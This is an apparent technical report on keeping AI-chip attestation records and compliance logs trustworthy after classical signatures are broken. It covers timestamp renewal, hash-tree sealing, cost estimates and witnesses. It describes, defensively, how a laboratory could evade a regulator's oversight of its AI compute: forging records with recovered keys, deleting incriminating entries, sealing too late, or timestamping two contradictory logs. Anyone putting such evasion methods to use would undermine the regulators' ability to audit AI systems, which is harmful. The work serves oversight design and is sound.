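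Other blockchains may be easier to rewrite. Ethereum chooses its blocks by votes that participants sign on an elliptic curve, so a forger would have no comparable work to repeat. In private ledgers, a few companies typically sign each block. A forger who recovered enough old keys could write a different history for either kind, and a newcomer without a saved copy could not tell which history was real. This affects a scheme by Brînzea and colleagues, described by Dilly and Martina, that backs up classical timestamp tokens by recording them in Ethereum or the private ledger Hyperledger Fabric. The scheme would help against a dishonest timestamp authority today, but after classical signatures are broken it would depend on somebody having saved the ledger beforehand.

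Every method here would fail if somebody broke the hash function. The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 are unlikely to include such a break, because the NIST standards that Anthropic and OpenAI called unaffected include SLH-DSA, which is built entirely from hashes and can use SHA-256. A practical way to find an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash would contradict their statement.

| Evidence of the date | What a forger needs after the break | Precision |
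|---|---|---|
| RSA or ECDSA token | The authority's signing key, recovered from its certificate | About a second |
| ML-DSA or SLH-DSA token | The authority's help, or its stolen key | About a second |
| Root in a weekly newspaper | Control of the surviving copies | A week |
| Root in Bitcoin | Years of repeated work, and no saved copy of the true chain | An hour or two |

The laboratory can get a signed token from a timestamp authority within minutes of making a record, then anchor the token's hash in Bitcoin the same day. If the authority uses classical signatures, a forger in 2036 can sign a fake token but cannot put its hash into a block from 2027. If the authority is corrupt, it can misdate the record by a few hours at most. That might be enough to hide what a chip was running at 14:00, so a regulator who cares about the exact hour needs more than one party to confirm the time.

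## How is an archive sealed again before its signatures can be forged?

A timestamp token is itself signed, and that signature's scheme may also fail, so an archive that has to last for decades needs new timestamps over its old ones. People often call this "re-signing", but they also use that word when the original signer signs an old record again with a new key, which is a different procedure and proves something else.

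### Signing again or sealing

Suppose the laboratory gets a post-quantum signing key in 2029 and uses it to sign the record of 12 May 2027. A regulator who checks the new signature in 2036 can tell that the laboratory vouched for the record, but not when. The new signature also adds no evidence that the chip produced the record. Only the chip could renew its own signature, and a chip that can sign only with P-384 cannot produce a post-quantum one.

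CENSUS's *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* raises the same objection for banks, arguing that a fresh signature shows when a document was re-signed, not who first signed it or when. CENSUS, a security company that builds preservation systems, adds that re-signing millions of documents is expensive. Computing time is probably not the main expense, since ML-DSA took a median of 20 to 23 milliseconds and RSA about 30 when Dilly and Martina signed files directly. Getting every original signer to take part is harder. Some will have closed or lost interest, and a laboratory has little reason to re-sign a log entry that incriminates it.

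Signing again does have one good use. If the laboratory puts an ML-DSA signature on its compliance log, it can't later disown an entry by claiming that someone forged it with a quantum computer. A regulator could reasonably ask for this signature as well as a seal. Kao suggests adding one to recent, higher-risk records, with the new key kept inside a protected area of the processor.

An archive usually checks the old signature, leaves it unchanged and puts a timestamp over it. Germany added a duty of this kind to its signature rules in 2001. The lawyers Fischer-Dieskau and Wilke explained in 2006 that the new signature was a safeguard for the old one and "not a declaration of intent", so it did not matter who added it. A qualified timestamp was enough, and one could cover many documents.

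The current German act still requires whoever keeps data with qualified signatures to protect the data anew, where necessary, before the old signatures lose their security value, according to *TR-ESOR-M.3* (2018). BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, published this document as part of its technical guideline on preserving signed documents, and has since issued version 1.3 of the guideline. The act would probably not compel a German laboratory to seal its chips' attestation records, but the method works for any signature.

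BSI also says a timestamp over the signature alone would satisfy the act. But for ECDSA, the first seal should also cover the record and its certificates, so nobody can fit the old signature to a new record.

Signing software can store the certificates, the revocation data and a timestamp inside the signed document, so that people can still check the signature after the issuer has closed. BIT's *LTV vs. Beweiswerterhaltung (Übersignatur bei Algorithmen Bruch)*, a note from the Swiss federal government's IT office, warns that this gives no protection against a broken algorithm, since the stored material relies on signatures too. BIT holds the archive responsible for adding a new signature in time, though it admits its sources never say so explicitly.

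### One timestamp for many records

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, also known as RFC 4998 (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), sets out the standard method. It was written for signed data that people must keep for 30 years or more. An evidence record is a file that holds, in order, all the timestamps an archive has obtained for a piece of data, together with the hashes that connect the data to them.

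Take four records that the chip made on 12 May 2027, at 13:00, 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. The archive packs each one into a file with its signature and certificates, which gives four files, *d*₁ to *d*₄. It hashes each file with SHA-384 to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*root* = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The archive sorts each pair before hashing it, so a checker doesn't need to know which hash came first. At 16:05 the archive sends the root to a timestamp authority and gets back a token, *T*₁. Few authorities offer post-quantum tokens, so suppose this one signs with RSA.

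To prove the age of the 14:00 record, a checker recomputes the root from *d*₂, *h*₁ and *h*₃₄ and compares it with the hash in *T*₁. Gondrom and colleagues call this short list of hashes a reduced hash tree.

The archive can delete the 13:00 record without spoiling the proofs for the other three, because those proofs need only its hash. BSI counts this as an advantage for data protection. For AI oversight it is also a weakness, since a laboratory could delete the incriminating 14:00 record and the neighbouring records would still verify. The hash *h*₂ would remain in the evidence for the 13:00 record, but the laboratory could say it was filler, which the standard allows archives to add to even out a tree. To guard against gaps, a regulator could require the archive to put a list of every chip, hour and hash under the same root.

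### Renewing the timestamp

By November 2029 the archive expects RSA to become unsafe within a few years. The hashes are still sound, so only the token needs protection. The archive carries out a timestamp renewal:

1. It stores inside *T*₁ the certificates and revocation data that somebody will need to check it.
2. It checks *T*₁.
3. It hashes *T*₁ with SHA-384, the function it used for the tree.
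4. It sends that hash to an authority that signs with ML-DSA, and receives a second token, *T*₂.
5. It adds *T*₂ to the evidence for all four records.

The archive never opens the records. If it has thousands of old tokens, it can hash them into a new tree and renew them all with one new token. The placement in step 1 matters because no timestamp covers the standard's optional field for certificates and revocation data. After the break, a forger could replace a classically signed revocation list in that field.

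*T*₂ shows that *T*₁ existed in November 2029, when nobody could forge an RSA signature. The first authority must therefore have issued *T*₁, and *T*₁ dates the root to 12 May 2027.

A forger who recovers the first authority's RSA key in 2036 can still sign a false token dated 12 May 2027. But the forger also needs an ML-DSA token from 2029 that covers the false token, and the real 2029 token, *T*₂, covers a different hash.

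### Renewing the hash tree

Suppose researchers find a serious weakness in SHA-384 in 2044. If somebody can eventually create a false file whose hash is *h*₂, that file will fit the old tree, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ will support it as well as they support the true record. Another timestamp renewal would not help, because it would cover only the old tokens and, through them, the old hashes.

The archive has to go back to the records with a new hash function, *H*′. Let *c*₂ be all the evidence so far for the 14:00 record, meaning its reduced hash tree, *T*₁ and *T*₂. The archive computes

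*n*₂ = *H*′(*H*′(*d*₂), *H*′(*c*₂))

and does the same for the other three records. It then combines the results into a new tree,

*root*′ = *H*′(*H*′(*n*₁, *n*₂), *H*′(*n*₃, *n*₄))

and obtains a third token, *T*₃, for the new root. The new tree ties each record to its own history, so *T*₃ shows that this exact file and this exact evidence already existed in 2044, before anybody could match a SHA-384 hash.

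Hash-tree renewal is much more work than timestamp renewal because the archive must read every record again. It also leaves out any record the archive has deleted or lost. The archive would probably get some warning that its hash function was weakening, since finding any two files with the same hash is easier than finding one that matches a given file, and researchers would likely manage the easier attack first.

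Somebody who checks the 14:00 record in 2050 has to confirm that each token was still sound when the archive obtained the next.

| Token | Date | What it covers | What had to be secure, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁, signed with RSA | 12 May 2027 | The root of the SHA-384 tree | RSA until November 2029, SHA-384 until 2044 |
| *T*₂, signed with ML-DSA | November 2029 | The hash of *T*₁ | ML-DSA and SHA-384 until 2044 |
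| *T*₃, signed with a scheme trusted in 2044 | 2044 | A new tree over the records and all earlier evidence | That scheme and *H*′ until the day of the check |

### Knowing when to renew

The example leaves out routine renewals. *ELSA* (2018) models a doctor's office that keeps health records for 100 years and renews the signatures on its evidence every two years, because certificates typically last that long. The office starts with RSA and switches to XMSS, a hash-based post-quantum scheme, by 2030. With renewals every two years, the archive in the example would add seven more tokens between *T*₂ and *T*₃.

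However, a timetable doesn't protect an archive if an algorithm is unexpectedly broken between renewals. If the office renews with RSA in 2028 and plans its next renewal for 2030, a break of RSA in 2029 ruins the chain. According to Fischer-Dieskau and Wilke, Germany's old rules tried to give archives notice by requiring a federal agency to publish a list of suitable algorithms at least once a year and forecast, at least six years ahead, how long each would remain suitable. *Warum digitale Signaturen altern und wie man trotzdem ihren Wert erhält* (2009), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, likewise says that signatures lose significant value after six years at the latest. Such forecasts suit a slow decline, in which ordinary computers gradually catch up with short keys. They are less useful against a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery that somebody keeps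 secret.

Gondrom and colleagues allowed for an archive learning only afterwards that an algorithm had already failed when the archive relied on it. Many authorities use the same algorithm, so their tokens would all fail together. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend at least two separate evidence records for the same data, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature schemes. For the four chip records, that could mean one chain with SHA-384 and ML-DSA and another with SHA3-512 and SLH-DSA. Dilly and Martina suggest getting both kinds of token for a single root, which takes less work but leaves both chains dependent on one hash function.

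Alhemeiri (2026), in the draft *Post-Quantum Evidence Records with Algorithm Agility (Wathīqa Profile)*, proposes a version of the format for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Each renewal signs the data again with a different signature scheme, names that scheme and commits to the previous step. Timestamp renewal in RFC 4998 exists partly for the case in which an authority's signature algorithm weakens, so Alhemeiri goes too far in presenting the sudden failure of an algorithm as a problem the RFC does not address. The draft's more useful point, which also applies to the original format, is that once a scheme breaks, a record that nobody has renewed is no stronger than that scheme.

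### A proof with a condition

Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann proved mathematically in *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems* that evidence records are secure. Proofs about signatures normally assume a limit on the attacker's total computing, which doesn't suit an archive with no end date because an attacker with unlimited time can eventually exceed any limit. Geihs and colleagues therefore used a framework by Canetti and colleagues that limits the attacker's memory and how much the attacker can compute in each unit of time.

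The proof compares two systems. The real system uses ordinary timestamp signatures. In the ideal system, each timestamp service also keeps a list of everything it has signed and rejects anything else, even if the signature passes the mathematical check. Forgery in the ideal system is therefore impossible unless a service fails. Geihs and colleagues show that, over any limited period without such a failure, an attacker has only a negligible chance of telling the two systems apart. A forged timestamp would reveal the difference, because the real system would accept it and the ideal system would reject it, so the attacker's chance of forging one in that period is also negligible.

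Services in the model retire on a schedule. Each one issues timestamps for a fixed period, and the archive then has one more period of the same length to renew them. If the period is two years, the archive has two years to renew a timestamp issued on a service's last day.

The proof requires the archive to check the existing timestamp at every renewal and to stop if the check fails. A later reader then checks only the newest timestamp and trusts the archive, as a notary, for the rest, whereas under RFC 4998 the reader checks the whole chain. Geihs and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only the modified version. They could not easily extend it to the original because the model limits how much data a reader can process at a time, while the chain can grow without a comparable limit.

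A chain renewed every two years has about 50 tokens after a century, and a computer can easily check them all. An archive should check the old token at each renewal, because an error is easier to repair then than decades later, but the reader should still check the whole chain. The reader's check matters most when the laboratory under suspicion runs the archive, because a regulator who looked only at the newest token would be trusting that laboratory to have checked all the others.

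Weinert and colleagues point out that checking documents first makes a notary more likely than an ordinary timestamp service to catch a bad signature, but also requires it to see more of the data, which may be confidential. In one design, the notary also replaces the old chain with a fresh statement of the original date, so a dishonest notary could backdate a document.

Geihs and colleagues point out other limits of the model. It fixes the attacker's computing speed for the whole life of the archive, although computers get faster, and it does not cover timestamps that rely on linked hashes. It also treats the hash function as perfectly random. These simplifications are reasonable for a first proof, but an archive can't use the result to decide how long to wait between renewals.

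### What belongs under the seal?

Neither the standard nor the proof settles which facts about an old signature the archive should preserve. Dilly and Martina answer that question for organisations that cannot replace their classical signatures yet. They assume that somebody signs a document at time *t*ₛ, that the archive checks and seals it at *t*ₚ, and that an attacker gets a suitable quantum computer at *t*_q. Their method works only if

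*t*ₛ < *t*ₚ < *t*_q

At *t*ₚ the archive assembles a package with seven parts. The middle column applies their list to the chip's record.

| Part of the package | For the record of 14:00 on 12 May 2027 | Why a later checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The chip's serial number, the date and the hour | To match the package to the right file |
| Hash of the document | The hash of the attestation record | To detect any change to the record, which can stay in other storage |
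| Classical signature | The chip's ECDSA signature | To repeat the original check |
| Certificate chain | The certificates from the attestation key to the maker's root | To see whose key it was |
| Revocation data | The maker's statement of which certificates it had revoked | To see whether the key was in good standing |
| Result of the check | Whether the signature and chain passed | To see what the archive found at the time |
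| Policy | The rules that the archive applied | To interpret the result |

The archive hashes each package, combines the hashes into a tree and gets a post-quantum timestamp for the root. Maniatis and colleagues pointed out that each certificate is itself a signed document, so it needs a timestamp too. An archive can timestamp and store a certificate once for all the documents that rely on it.

A later checker recomputes the hashes, verifies the timestamp, and determines whether *t*ₚ came before the classical algorithm became unsafe. If so, the checker reports what the archive found at *t*ₚ. Dilly and Martina are careful not to call this a new confirmation of the signature.

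If the hash function and the post-quantum signature remain secure, and the authority gave the right time, nobody can alter the package after *t*ₚ without detection. This remains true even if ECDSA is later broken, although forgers can still produce false records outside the archive. The method does not detect signatures forged before *t*ₚ, or correct a faulty check or a badly chosen policy.

The last limit is less serious if the archive has kept all seven parts. Suppose the laboratory's software marked every record "valid" without checking it. A regulator in 2036 could still run the old ECDSA check on the sealed signature, and the result would be meaningful because the seal shows that the signature existed before ECDSA was broken. Relying on the stored result alone would be a mistake.

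Checking before sealing also catches accidental faults. Alhemeiri's software ties each seal to a signed random number from a public service. On 5 September 2026 the service published numbers with a reference to a new certificate, but their signatures matched neither the new key nor the old one. The draft's rule is to refuse to seal in such a case.

### The prototype

Dilly and Martina built part of this design by extending PreserveEU, an open-source service that produces evidence records. They took four PDF files of 18 to 1,018 KiB and signed each one ten times under each of seven signature settings, producing 280 signed objects. The software checked the objects, hashed each one into its own tree and obtained a timestamp for every root. They repeated the timestamping step with six kinds of timestamp signature.

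| Signature on the timestamp | Median time to issue (ms) | Size of one evidence record (KiB) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with SHA-512 | 29 | 9.95 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 3 | 23.00 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 | 30.13 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 6 | 39.49 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128F | 147 | 94.42 |
| SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256F | 436.5 | 265.27 |

The timings come from one computer with no special cryptographic hardware. Dilly and Martina consider the differences between the three ML-DSA versions too small to rank them. The two SLH-DSA versions offer different levels of security, so the difference in their timings doesn't show that one hash function is slower than the other.

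Checking the old signature on an RSA-signed object took a median of 91 or 96 milliseconds, depending on the hash function, which is at least 15 times as long as issuing an ML-DSA-65 timestamp token. An archive must check every record, while one token can serve a whole tree, so the checks would probably take most of the computing in a large archive. A bigger tree adds little to the size of the evidence, about 215 bytes per record for each extra level. The tree of four records above would therefore need roughly 430 bytes more per record than a tree of one.

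The prototype implements only part of the design. It hashed each signed object as it arrived, with its content, signature and certificates, but did not build the full package, which also includes the check result and policy. The token issuer ran on the same machine and had no independent source of time, so its tokens could be used to measure the overhead of a post-quantum timestamp but not to prove a date to an outsider. Dilly and Martina did not test either kind of renewal or the checking of ECDSA signatures, which the chips produce. No one has yet shown the whole process working on attestation records.

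### Sealing too late

Sealing an archive after its signature scheme has been broken protects any false records in it along with the true ones. Suppose somebody secretly breaks P-384 in March 2031. In June, the laboratory gets access to the method and replaces the true 14:00 record with a false one. In September, it has its archive sealed, and the seal protects the false record even though the regulator's cut-off date of 31 December 2031 is still three months away.

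The archive checks the false record, and the signature passes because the forger used the right key. The archive then adds the record's hash to a tree with the hashes of thousands of true records and gets an ML-DSA token. In 2036 all the hashes match and the token is genuine. The seal proves only that the false record existed in September 2031 with a signature that passed the check. A late seal is as likely on a forgery as on a genuine record, so it can't help a regulator tell them apart.

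*T 2.79 Ineffectual regeneration of digital signatures during archiving*, an entry in a catalogue of IT security threats, describes this failure. If the old scheme is already broken, or someone has worked out the signing key, an intruder can feed forged documents into the renewal process, and people will later take them for authentic. The entry also warns about archives that mistakenly give a valid new signature to a document whose old one was missing or invalid, and about documents that the renewal leaves out. A laboratory could deliberately leave out an incriminating record so that it stays easy to disown after the other records are sealed again.

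If the regulator learns in 2034 about the break and moves the cut-off back to February 2031, the false record fails, along with every true record that shares its seal. A checker should therefore compare the seal's date with the current cut-off each time instead of relying on an earlier verdict.

A late seal still has some value, because it rules out any forgery made after it. If the regulator opens its investigation in 2035, a seal from September 2031 shows that the laboratory did not invent the record in response. Fischer-Dieskau and Wilke took a similar view of documents not renewed in time under the German rules. They wrote that such a document lost its legal presumption of being genuine but was "not worthless", only harder to prove.

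Late renewal of a timestamp fails in the same way. If somebody breaks RSA before the archive obtains *T*₂, a forger can make a false *T*₁ dated 12 May 2027 and submit it for renewal. *T*₂ will then be a genuine token that covers a false *T*₁. An archive that had also anchored the real *T*₁ in Bitcoin in May 2027 could still show which *T*₁ was real.

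## What would sealing the records of a fleet of AI chips take?

Sealing the records would take very little signing, since one post-quantum timestamp a day could cover all 480,000 records that the fictional laboratory's chips produce daily. Collecting the records, checking their certificates and storing the originals would take far more work. The chips would also keep producing classically signed records for as long as they ran.

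### Three ways to protect a log

Kao has the most detailed plan for moving AI audit records to post-quantum signatures. The case study is the platform of Kao's employer, Codebat Technologies, which has not released the code because it is applying for patents. Kao took the speeds for post-quantum signatures from other people's benchmarks.

In Kao's layout, a record has eight 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte Ed25519 signature, 320 bytes in all. The layout allows at most 256 bytes for a signature, but the smallest post-quantum signature in Kao's comparison is 3,309 bytes. A record signed that way is about 11 times as large.

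Kao describes three ways to add the new signatures:

| Method | What the operator does | Post-quantum signatures | What a checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures | Signs each new record with the old scheme and a post-quantum one | One per new record | The same things as before |
| Re-signing | Signs each old record again inside protected hardware | One per old record | That nobody had altered the log by then, and that the operator re-signed it honestly |
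| Batch signing | Combines many old records into a hash tree and signs its root | One per batch | That the operator built the tree honestly from an unaltered log |

Putting two signatures on new records does not protect the old ones. If the laboratory starts doing this in January 2028, a forger in 2036 can date a false record 2027 and give it only a classical signature, like every genuine record from that year.

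Re-signing and batch signing cover old records, but a new signature from the operator has no trustworthy date. Kao assumes that the log was intact when the operator re-signed it, but a checker cannot tell when that was. None of the eight fields records a time.

The remedy is for an outside authority to timestamp the root of each batch. Batch signing then becomes the sealing described earlier, and the operator's signature on the root is optional.

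Kao compares the schemes using approximate speeds for one processor core:

| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per second | Checks per second | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (classical) | 64 | 35,000 | 12,000 | 320 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3.6 KB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 4.9 KB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 5 | 200 | 8.1 KB |

At these speeds, one core could re-sign 10 million records with ML-DSA-65 in a little over half an hour. Re-signing 100 million records in batches of 4,096 would take only 24,415 signatures, which the core could produce in less than five seconds. Kao points out that most of the work would then be hashing the records.

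### The arithmetic for 20,000 chips

The laboratory's chips make 876,480,000 records in the 1,826 days from January 2025 to December 2029. Kao's figures give these totals:

| Method | Signatures | Signing time on one core | Size of the signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 on every record | 876,480,000 | 2 days | 2.9 TB |
| SLH-DSA-128s on every record | 876,480,000 | 5.6 years | 6.9 TB |
| ML-DSA-65 on one batch a day | 1,826 | Under a second | 6 MB |
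| SLH-DSA-128s on one batch a day | 1,826 | 6 minutes | 14 MB |

With batches, a checker also needs the hashes that connect a record to the root of its tree. A day's tree has 19 levels, because 2^19 (524,288) is the first power of two above 480,000. The proof for one record is therefore 19 hashes, or 608 bytes with SHA-256 and 912 bytes with SHA-384.

Storing a proof for every record would take 533 GB with SHA-256. The laboratory can instead store one hash per record, 28 GB in total, and compute each proof on request.

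A timestamp token is larger than a bare signature because it includes certificates and other data. Based on Dilly and Martina's measurements, 1,826 evidence files with ML-DSA-65 tokens would take up about 56 MB. But if the laboratory wrote a separate evidence file for every record, each file would repeat the same token, and the total would be about 31 TB. That is ten times the storage needed to sign every record individually, so an archive should produce per-record files only on request.

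### Where the real cost lies

Even 2.9 TB fits on a single hard disk. The expensive jobs would be much the same whichever signature scheme the laboratory chose.

A laboratory would have to find the records before it could seal them. According to NVIDIA, four of the GB200 switch tray's five attesting parts report through the tray's management controller, but the TPM's measurements are available only through a separate management network. A laboratory that collected everything from the controller would have no TPM records. The tray's command-line tool also leaves some fields out of its plain-text output, and the operator has to request a different format to get the signed data. An archive of saved text output might therefore contain no signatures to seal, and the laboratory could not go back and collect them.

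The certificates behind a GPU's expected firmware values need checking too. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's verifier reports whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked, whether the revocation service's signature passed, and whether the service's response was fresh. The verifier has to query that service during the check, and the service may have closed by 2036, so the archive should save the signed response itself.

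The laboratory can check each certificate chain once and reuse the result for all the records that rely on it, but it has to check each record's signature separately. At a tenth of the speed Kao gives for Ed25519, one core would need about eight and a half days to check all the signatures. At the speed of Dilly and Martina's software, which also has to process whole documents, one core would need two and a half years, and 64 cores would need two weeks. Staff time could cost more than computing, because if one record in 10,000 failed, staff would have to explain 87,648 failures.

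The laboratory also has to keep the original files, since a sealed hash proves nothing about a file that no longer exists. If each attestation record and its certificates take up 10 KB, the fleet's records need 8.8 TB. Compliance logs can require much more storage. An entry in Kao's format contains only hashes of the model, code and data, so an investigator can't examine the model unless the laboratory has kept it. Two checkpoints of the trillion-weight model mentioned earlier take up 4 TB, more than ML-DSA-65 signatures on all the fleet's records.

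### Seal the backlog first

The laboratory could seal the records before finishing the slow jobs. At the end of 2026 it has 350,400,000 unsealed records. At 10 KB each, they take up 3.5 TB, which one core could hash in about two hours at 500 MB a second. The laboratory could combine the hashes into one tree, get one timestamp for the whole backlog that day, and check the signatures over the following weeks.

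Dilly and Martina check first and seal afterwards, which catches faults while people can still repair them. For a backlog, sealing first is safer because nobody knows how much time is left before the break. The laboratory can check signatures later, but it has to find and seal any certificates and revocation answers missing from the first seal before the break as well.

If the laboratory can't seal everything at once, it should start with records signed on 256-bit curves. Valsorda suspects that these are the curves the undisclosed weaknesses affect, and Ed25519, the scheme Kao's platform uses, relies on one of them. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome plans to stop trusting intermediate certificates (those between a website's certificate and the root) that use P-256, another of these curves, but will still accept ones that use 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett infers that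 P-256 is now probably the weaker of the two. Soghoian reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier has also heard that P-256 is broken, from a source he considers reliable. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, so an attack might still be too expensive to use. None of this confirms a weakness, but the laboratory loses nothing by sealing these records first.

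### Chips that can only sign the old way

A software update can move a compliance log to ML-DSA, but a chip's key and signature scheme may be fixed in hardware. Garrett says most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Owners who distrust P-256 can switch such a TPM to RSA, which signs much more slowly, but not to ML-DSA.

It is less clear whether new firmware could let AI chips sign attestation records with ML-DSA. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the security processor in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from read-only memory, then checks the next piece of firmware with a 3,072-bit RSA signature. That signature protects the start-up process, not attestation records, so it doesn't settle the question. It does show that NVIDIA fixed part of the chip's security design at the factory.

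Even if new firmware gave an old chip an ML-DSA key, something would have to certify that the key belonged to the chip, and the chip's built-in identity key can only do so with a classical signature. After the break, a forger could recover the identity key and use it to certify their own ML-DSA key. Valsorda argues more generally that authentication is not secure until every vulnerable root of trust is gone.

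The maker could fix this by re-enrolling the chip before the break. The chip would use its old key to sign its new public key, and the maker would check that signature and issue a post-quantum certificate. NVIDIA certifies the switch tray's TPM key at a provisioning facility before the tray ships. Repeating the process for thousands of devices in customers' data centres would take a lot of work, though it would probably be cheaper than replacing the hardware.

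Until that happens, the laboratory has to seal each record soon after it arrives. Its collection server can add every incoming record to the current tree and send the root to a timestamp authority at regular intervals.

Garrett argues for keeping weak keys in hardware anyway. Extracting a key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in a TPM may be safer than a stronger key on a disk. For an archive, the comparison depends on who the forger is. A rival has no access to the laboratory's chips, so a mathematical attack would give it a way to forge records that it lacked before. The laboratory owns the chips and may already be able to pay someone to extract a key from one of them. (GPUs may be harder to open than TPMs, so Garrett's price is only a rough guide.) A regulator who suspects the laboratory therefore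 has reason to want prompt seals even if P-384 is never broken.

### How often to seal

Suppose the laboratory seals its records every *s* hours and someone secretly breaks P-384 at some unknown moment. The seals made before then protect everything they cover, however long it takes the public to learn of the break. Of the records that already exist, only those waiting for their first seal are in doubt, and there are at most

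20,000 × *s*

| Interval | Existing records left in doubt, at most | Timestamps over five years | Hashes in each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 20,000 | 43,824 | 15 |
| A day | 480,000 | 1,826 | 19 |
| A week | 3,360,000 | 261 | 22 |
| A year | about 176 million | 5 | 28 |
| All at the end | 876,480,000 | 1 | 30 |

Hourly sealing is the sensible default because it needs little storage and few tokens. Its evidence files would take up about 1.3 GB over the five years with ML-DSA-65 tokens. It would need an authority willing to issue 24 tokens a day, and preferably a second one so that records don't pile up unsealed when the first is offline.

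A short interval between seals protects records less if the chips sign them after the break. The seals still show when the records existed, but not that the chips signed them. For example, someone at the laboratory who secretly had a chip's signing key in June 2031 could invent a record at 14:00 and have it sealed at 15:00 with everything else.

The forger would have to act before 15:00, though. With hourly seals, nobody can wait until a regulator asks questions in 2036 and then invent a record with a seal from 2031. The forger has to know in advance which hour needs a false record, already have the key, and keep the genuine record out of the tree.

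### Which signature should the seal use?

The seal has to outlast the classical signatures under it, so the choice of signature scheme matters more for the seal than for any single record. ML-DSA is the obvious candidate because it is fast and compact. Its security depends on certain problems about finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard even for a quantum computer.

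To keep its keys small, ML-DSA uses structured lattices, made of blocks that follow an algebraic pattern. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time. If *n* is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the time grows as

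*n*^O(log *n*)

This is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected, but such an attack can still need an enormous number of steps at small sizes. In an invented example, an older attack might need 2^*n* steps for blocks of size *n*, and a new one 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). The new attack would be faster for blocks of size 4,096, with 2^2880 steps against 2^4096, but slower for blocks of size 256, with 2^1280 steps against 2^256.

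ML-DSA uses blocks of size 256 at every security level, and higher levels use more blocks. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack gains an advantage only with far larger blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break ML-DSA-44, the weakest version.

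Experts disagree slightly about what to do. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advises people already using ML-DSA to do nothing yet, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also wants the move to post-quantum cryptography to continue, but it expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers. These attacks are slightly faster than expected and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

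Valsorda finds the lattice result reassuring because it suggests that the AI companies have tried to break ML-DSA and found nothing better. This assumes the companies disclose what they find, but they have withheld their methods for attacking other cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the withheld findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which supports Valsorda's view. But this evidence covers only attacks known in late 2026, and a seal made now may have to last for years before anyone renews it.

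For an archive, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's advice is easy to follow. SLH-DSA is built from hash functions, and a sealed archive already depends on one for its tree. If both use the same hash function, SLH-DSA adds almost no new mathematical assumptions, whereas ML-DSA adds one about lattices. SLH-DSA is best suited to large batches, rather than the small ones Kao suggests, because signing a root takes the same time whether it covers ten records or 480,000. Kao considers it too slow for re-signing individual records.

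A laboratory that does classified work might need to keep ML-DSA alongside an SLH-DSA seal. Valsorda notes that the NSA's rules for National Security Systems allow only ML-DSA for general-purpose signatures, and only in its strongest version, ML-DSA-87.

The best choice is therefore to obtain a token of each kind for the same root, as Dilly and Martina suggest. By their measurements, hourly sealing with both ML-DSA-87 and a 256-bit version of SLH-DSA would add about 14 GB over five years and take the authorities between five and six hours of computing in total.

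This helps only if the regulator requires both tokens, because if either were enough, a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme. A forger who breaks ML-DSA still can't produce the SLH-DSA token, while a genuine record passes because its archive has had both tokens from the start.

Until post-quantum timestamp tokens are easier to get, the laboratory should use whatever independent timestamp is available, even one signed with RSA, and renew it with both classical and post-quantum tokens as soon as it can.

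## What do independent witnesses add to a timestamp?

A timestamp shows that a log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. Suppose one of the laboratory's models fails a safety test on 12 May 2027. The laboratory writes two versions of its compliance log, one recording a failure and the other a pass, and signs both. It sends both hashes to a timestamp authority and gets back two genuine tokens. The authority receives only hashes, so it cannot tell that the logs contradict each other. In 2036 the laboratory produces whichever version suits it and deletes the other. This deception doesn't require a quantum computer, and post-quantum tokens would not prevent it.

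Racioppi's proposed log for AI agents has this weakness. It timestamps a hash of each batch of records, and Racioppi says an auditor can then check that the log is complete without trusting the operator. But an operator who keeps two logs can get valid timestamps for both. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, is more cautious about a similar log of AI policy decisions, acknowledging that its signer could show different people different versions and that detecting this would take external witnesses.

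A witness is an independent party that receives and keeps a log's hashes as the log grows, and confirms that it has seen only one version of the log. According to *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard for logs that operators keep private, a timestamp shows only that a hash existed at a given time, while a witness also confirms that the new hash extends the last one it accepted from the same log.

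### One round with a witness

Transparency logs, which list things like website certificates or software releases for anyone to inspect, already use witnesses. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out how a log and a witness communicate. The log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the log's name, its number of entries and the root hash of a tree built over them.

Suppose the laboratory's log had four entries at 14:00 and has eight at 15:00. The two roots are

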